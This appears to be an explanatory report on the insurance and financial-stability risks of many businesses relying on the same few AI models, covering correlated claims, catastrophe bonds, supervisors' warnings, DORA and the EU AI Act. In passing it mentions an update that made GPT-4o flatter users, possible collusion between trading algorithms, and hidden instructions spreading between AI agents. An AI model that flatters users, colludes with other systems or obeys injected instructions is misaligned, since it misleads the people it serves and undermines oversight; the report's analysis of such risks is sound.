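An insurer might sell 500 policies that each have a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will face 12 or fewer in 99.8% of years, so $120 million is enough to meet the 1-in-200 standard. If every claim comes from a fault in the same AI model, all 500 policies produce claims together, and the insurer pays $5 billion in one year out of 100 on average and nothing in the others. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs about 42 times as much money available in the second.

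Investors expect a return on that money. At 8% a year, and ignoring expenses, each customer would pay

independent claims: $100,000 + 0.08 × $120 million / 500 = about $119,000,

one shared fault: $100,000 + 0.08 × $5 billion / 500 = $900,000.

Few businesses would pay $900,000 a year for $10 million of cover that they have a 1% chance of using.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They call reliance on a few foundation models the "clearest genuinely novel insurability frontier". The risk passes two of their six tests of insurability, because the failures are random and the businesses that suffer them don't cause them deliberately. It partly passes a third, which is whether the chance and cost of a loss can be assessed. It fails the other three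 because the losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit and the premium would be too high for customers.

Leung and colleagues found no publicly advertised product that covers such losses across many insurers. They relied mostly on what companies say about their products, since the contracts are rarely public. An insurer that knows all its policies can add up their limits, as in the $5 billion example, so the maximum loss isn't always unlimited. It can't easily do this for silent cover, because it doesn't know which policies a court would make it pay on.

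Hurricanes also cause correlated losses, but an insurer can balance Florida storms against Japanese earthquakes. An insurer could similarly cover customers of several AI suppliers, but losses can spread even where the suppliers differ, according to a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026). This fits the evidence that AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

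Insurers could also pass the largest AI losses to investors through a catastrophe bond, but Leung and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on what should trigger payment. A hurricane bond can use a measurement such as wind speed. An AI bond might pay out if a supplier's service is down for 12 hours, but it would have paid nothing when OpenAI's GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, because the service kept running. If the bond paid whenever a supplier reversed an update, investors could lose money over a fault that cost insurers nothing.

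Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements to come first. AI suppliers already promise to cover some copyright claims, and businesses can arrange a second supplier. Companies in the same industry might next form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A government guarantee would probably come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to create one. The US government created one for terrorism after September 11, when insurers withdrew cover. Trout and colleagues report that construction froze and airlines stopped flying.

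### Estimating the accumulated loss

To set a sensible limit on its exposure, an insurer needs to know how much one AI failure could cost it across all its policies. The cyber risk firm CyberCube has begun to classify the possible events. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides them into six families, from copyright disputes to physical accidents. One family covers failures in the AI technology that many companies share, including an attack on it or its withdrawal from the market.

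Laux and colleagues also explain why insurers struggle to measure this risk. An outside scan of a company's systems can show that it uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. An outage would be a nuisance if the company uses Claude to draft newsletters, but could stop its business if it uses Claude to approve payments. A wrong answer could also send a payment to the wrong account. Insurers can ask the company how it uses AI, but that may change within months.

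The Lloyd's Market Association found the same lack of data when it surveyed its members about AI losses in mid-2025. The survey listed 65 scenarios and received 144 responses, but only four scenarios had enough to analyse.

| Scenario | How plausible (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's client bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
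| An AI fault stops a business's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A product designed or made by AI has to be recalled | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

The association concluded that underwriters were only modestly concerned. However, the survey scores measure the size of a single loss as a share of a typical policy's limit. An outage that costs each customer 15% of its limit would score as minor, even if it affected 5,000 customers with $10 million limits and the losses totaled $7.5 billion. The survey is therefore weak evidence that insurers could afford a shared failure.

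Actual outages give some idea of the scale. A failure at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. That is the total economic loss, so insurers probably paid much less. The top of the range is three times the bottom, even though the event had already happened. AIR's first estimate for Hurricane Andrew was off by much less than a factor of three.

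Trout and colleagues want fixed AI disaster scenarios with estimated 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 losses, as insurers already have for hurricanes. They also want someone to track what share of deployed AI agents depends on each supplier, which they say nobody does systematically.

Verisk and Moody's RMS are among the firms suggested for building the AI disaster scenarios. Both have the staff and customers to do it and already sell loss estimates to most large insurers. But if they come to dominate AI scenarios as well, insurers could share errors in their AI loss estimates too, and there are no past AI disasters to check those estimates against.

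### Warnings from financial supervisors

Supervisors of banks and markets worry more about AI models making the same trades than about insurance claims. The blogger elmerdata reports in *Algorithmic Monoculture* that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based traders could "take increasingly correlated positions". The committee thought this could happen if many of them used the same few AI models or data sets, or built very similar ones.

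If 100 funds use AI models that classify a piece of news in the same way, they may all try to sell the same bonds at once. Their sales would lower the price, which the models may classify as further bad news. The same sale by one fund alone might have been harmless.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, called for supervisors to get better information about such shared exposures. Its annual report also mentions herding and possible collusion between algorithms, according to elmerdata. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, identified convergence between AI systems as a concern in 2024.

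Meng and Chen tried to estimate how much convergence could worsen a crash. In their model of financial markets, AI traders share part of their information, and prices that they have moved feed back into their later predictions. If each round of this feedback is r times as large as the one before, the total effect is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

They estimate r at between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger than they would be without the feedback.

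The estimate comes from the US share holdings of 10,957 investment managers between 2013 and 2024. Meng and Chen infer how many of them used AI partly from how similar their holdings became. This measure is weak because portfolios can also become more alike for other reasons, such as managers copying a stock index. Most of the period also predates today's foundation models. The formula helps show how feedback can amplify a shared error, but the percentages are much less certain.

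Supervisors can miss this kind of risk if they check one company at a time. New York City requires an independent bias audit for some AI tools that employers use in hiring. An audit can show whether a tool treats one group of applicants worse than another, but it doesn't measure how many employers use the tool. According to elmerdata, a 2026 study by Bommasani and colleagues examined a single vendor's tools using 4.2 million job applications. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten. Applicants would have needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring that share below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

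### Critical suppliers and the EU AI Act

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let European financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. When deciding whether a supplier is critical, they consider how many important financial firms rely on it, how badly its failure would disrupt those firms and how easily the firms could switch.

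The first DORA list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google also develops frontier AI models, so DORA already applies to one leading AI developer, though Google is listed as a cloud company. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and it is unclear whether supervisors have designated either since.

DORA is better suited to outages than to shared mistakes. Banks notice immediately if a designated supplier's service stops, and supervisors can ask about its backup systems. But if the supplier's AI model keeps running while underestimating the risk of a certain kind of loan, there is no interruption to report. Supervisors would have to compare the model's predictions with how those loans later performed, as they would for any other risk model.

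Britain has a similar law, under which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and the financial regulators supervise them. The Treasury had not designated any company by January 2026, a year after the regulators' rules took effect. Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for scenario tests of AI, a request that Trout and colleagues support.

The EU AI Act applies to AI developers whether or not banks use their products. Since August 2025 it has put extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". They have to test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also consider how widely businesses use a model, and the law presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have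 access to it.

These duties could protect many users at once, because when a developer fixes a fault, all its customers get the fix. But the Act sets no limit on how many businesses may rely on one AI model. Trout and colleagues also point out that much of the information in incident reports will go only to the authorities, so insurers may not be able to use it to set prices.

### The insurance remedies and their AI counterparts

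Insurers and their supervisors have developed several methods to limit the damage from an error in a shared catastrophe model. Most of these methods have at least a partial counterpart in AI.

| Insurance remedy | AI counterpart | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| User responsibility: an insurer must understand and test a vendor's catastrophe model | A business answers for the AI model it uses | Partly. Courts can make a business pay for its AI tool's mistakes, and DORA keeps financial firms responsible for work they outsource. Most other businesses have no general duty to test an AI model first. |
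| Usage surveys, as in Bermuda | A regular count of which AI models businesses rely on, and for what | Only in part. Private surveys and payment data show who buys AI, but Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how agents depend on suppliers. |
| Fixed scenarios, as at Lloyd's | The same AI failure, put to every insurer or bank | At an early stage. CyberCube has sorted the possible events, and Trout and colleagues have called for scenarios with estimated losses. |
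| Public model review, as in Florida | A public body that examines an AI model on behalf of all its users | Partly. Government institutes test some frontier AI models for dangerous abilities, and the AI Act requires developers to run tests. Neither certifies that a model is accurate enough for a particular job. |
| Escrow of an old version | A copy of the AI model that the supplier can't change or withdraw | For open-weight AI models, yes. Users of closed ones normally depend on the supplier to keep an old version running. |
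| Safety loadings | Extra money or checking to allow for the AI model's errors | Partly. Insurers can charge more for uncertainty, and users can pay for more human checks, but most users hold no capital that they could increase. |

A business that uses AI can be held responsible for the AI's errors. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer a bereavement refund that its chatbot had described but that did not exist. The ruling gives businesses a reason to check their AI tools. Air Canada could correct its chatbot after one complaint, but a business that buys access to a closed foundation model usually can't inspect or repair the model.

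A regular usage survey would probably be the easiest remedy to add. Bermuda's supervisor asks insurers which catastrophe model vendors they use, and a bank supervisor could likewise ask banks about their AI suppliers. The supervisor would also have to ask what banks use each model for, because two banks that use the same model to summarise meetings share much less risk than two that use it to approve loans.

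### Users without capital, and failures that attackers cause

Insurers hold capital against large claims, so when a vendor raises its loss estimate, they can calculate how much more capital they need. A hospital has no similar calculation for its AI tools. If it learns that a tool misses 1% of patients' drug allergies, it can have staff check more records or stop using the tool, but extra capital would not protect the patients. Banks are more like insurers because they already hold capital against losses from errors and failed systems.

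AI failures also differ in that attackers can cause them deliberately. A hurricane is no more likely to strike because many insurers use the same software, but a widely used AI model is a more attractive target. Suppose an attacker must spend $3 million to find a serious flaw in an AI model, and can then steal $1,000 from each business that uses it. If 10,000 businesses use one model, the attacker makes a profit of $7 million. If the businesses are split equally among four models with different flaws, an attack on any one model brings in only $2.5 million, which is less than it costs.

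Model diversity could therefore make an attack less likely as well as less damaging. Insurers never got that benefit from catastrophe model vendors. With AI models, the benefit disappears if the same attack works on all four. Trout and colleagues describe attacks that might, such as hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next. They say researchers have so far only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

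Attackers also make the yearly chance of a failure harder to estimate, because they look for new methods when old ones stop working, so past attacks may be a poor guide to the next. AI models also change quickly. Trout and colleagues argue that prices based on past claims will always lag behind, and that insurers should test customers' AI systems directly. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. Insurers had very little loss data on it in the 1970s but, according to Trout and colleagues, rated the risks remarkably well with the help of engineers and inspections.

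### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that the market already provides some protection. Trout and colleagues say that most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another supplier, and that each supplier runs several AI models that fail in different ways. Suppliers also replace their technology so often that a hidden flaw may not last long. Trout and colleagues also note that failures between interacting AI agents have not yet caused catastrophic losses.

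But a backup helps more with outages than with wrong answers. Replacing a model quickly can remove an old flaw and introduce a new one for every customer on the same day, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also limited evidence of safety, because businesses have relied on AI agents for only a few years.

Hedden and Raghavan argued on theoretical grounds in 2026 that many complaints about shared hiring algorithms are weaker than they seem. If ten employers have one job each, the same number of applicants go without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ten. According to elmerdata, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved that, in a similar setting, a shared algorithm produces at least half the value of the best possible arrangement.

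Half is still a large loss, and the proof is about the value of choices such as whom to hire, so it doesn't limit the damage if a shared AI model disables thousands of businesses at once. Hedden and Raghavan's point about jobs doesn't apply when the number of people harmed isn't fixed. If one insurer's AI model wrongly denies medical claims, another insurer using a different model can approve its own patients' claims without taking anything from the first insurer's patients.

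Elmerdata also corrects a common reading of a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues. The study found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. A rule based only on how many companies use each foundation model could therefore misstate the risk. Two companies that train different models on the same data may make more similar decisions than two that adapt the same model in different ways.

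New rules could make AI systems more alike. If supervisors require every bank to document and test each AI model it uses, a bank may drop its second supplier to save money, much as Solvency II may discourage insurers from using a second catastrophe model. A common test can have a similar effect if developers train their AI models to pass it. According to Insurance Business, Pocock of Gallagher Re warns that public benchmarks can erase useful differences between AI models.

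These objections apply most strongly to rules that limit a supplier's market share or require every business to use several AI models. A usage survey costs much less and doesn't restrict anyone's choice. It could also support the case against stricter rules if it showed that most businesses with critical AI systems had a tested substitute.
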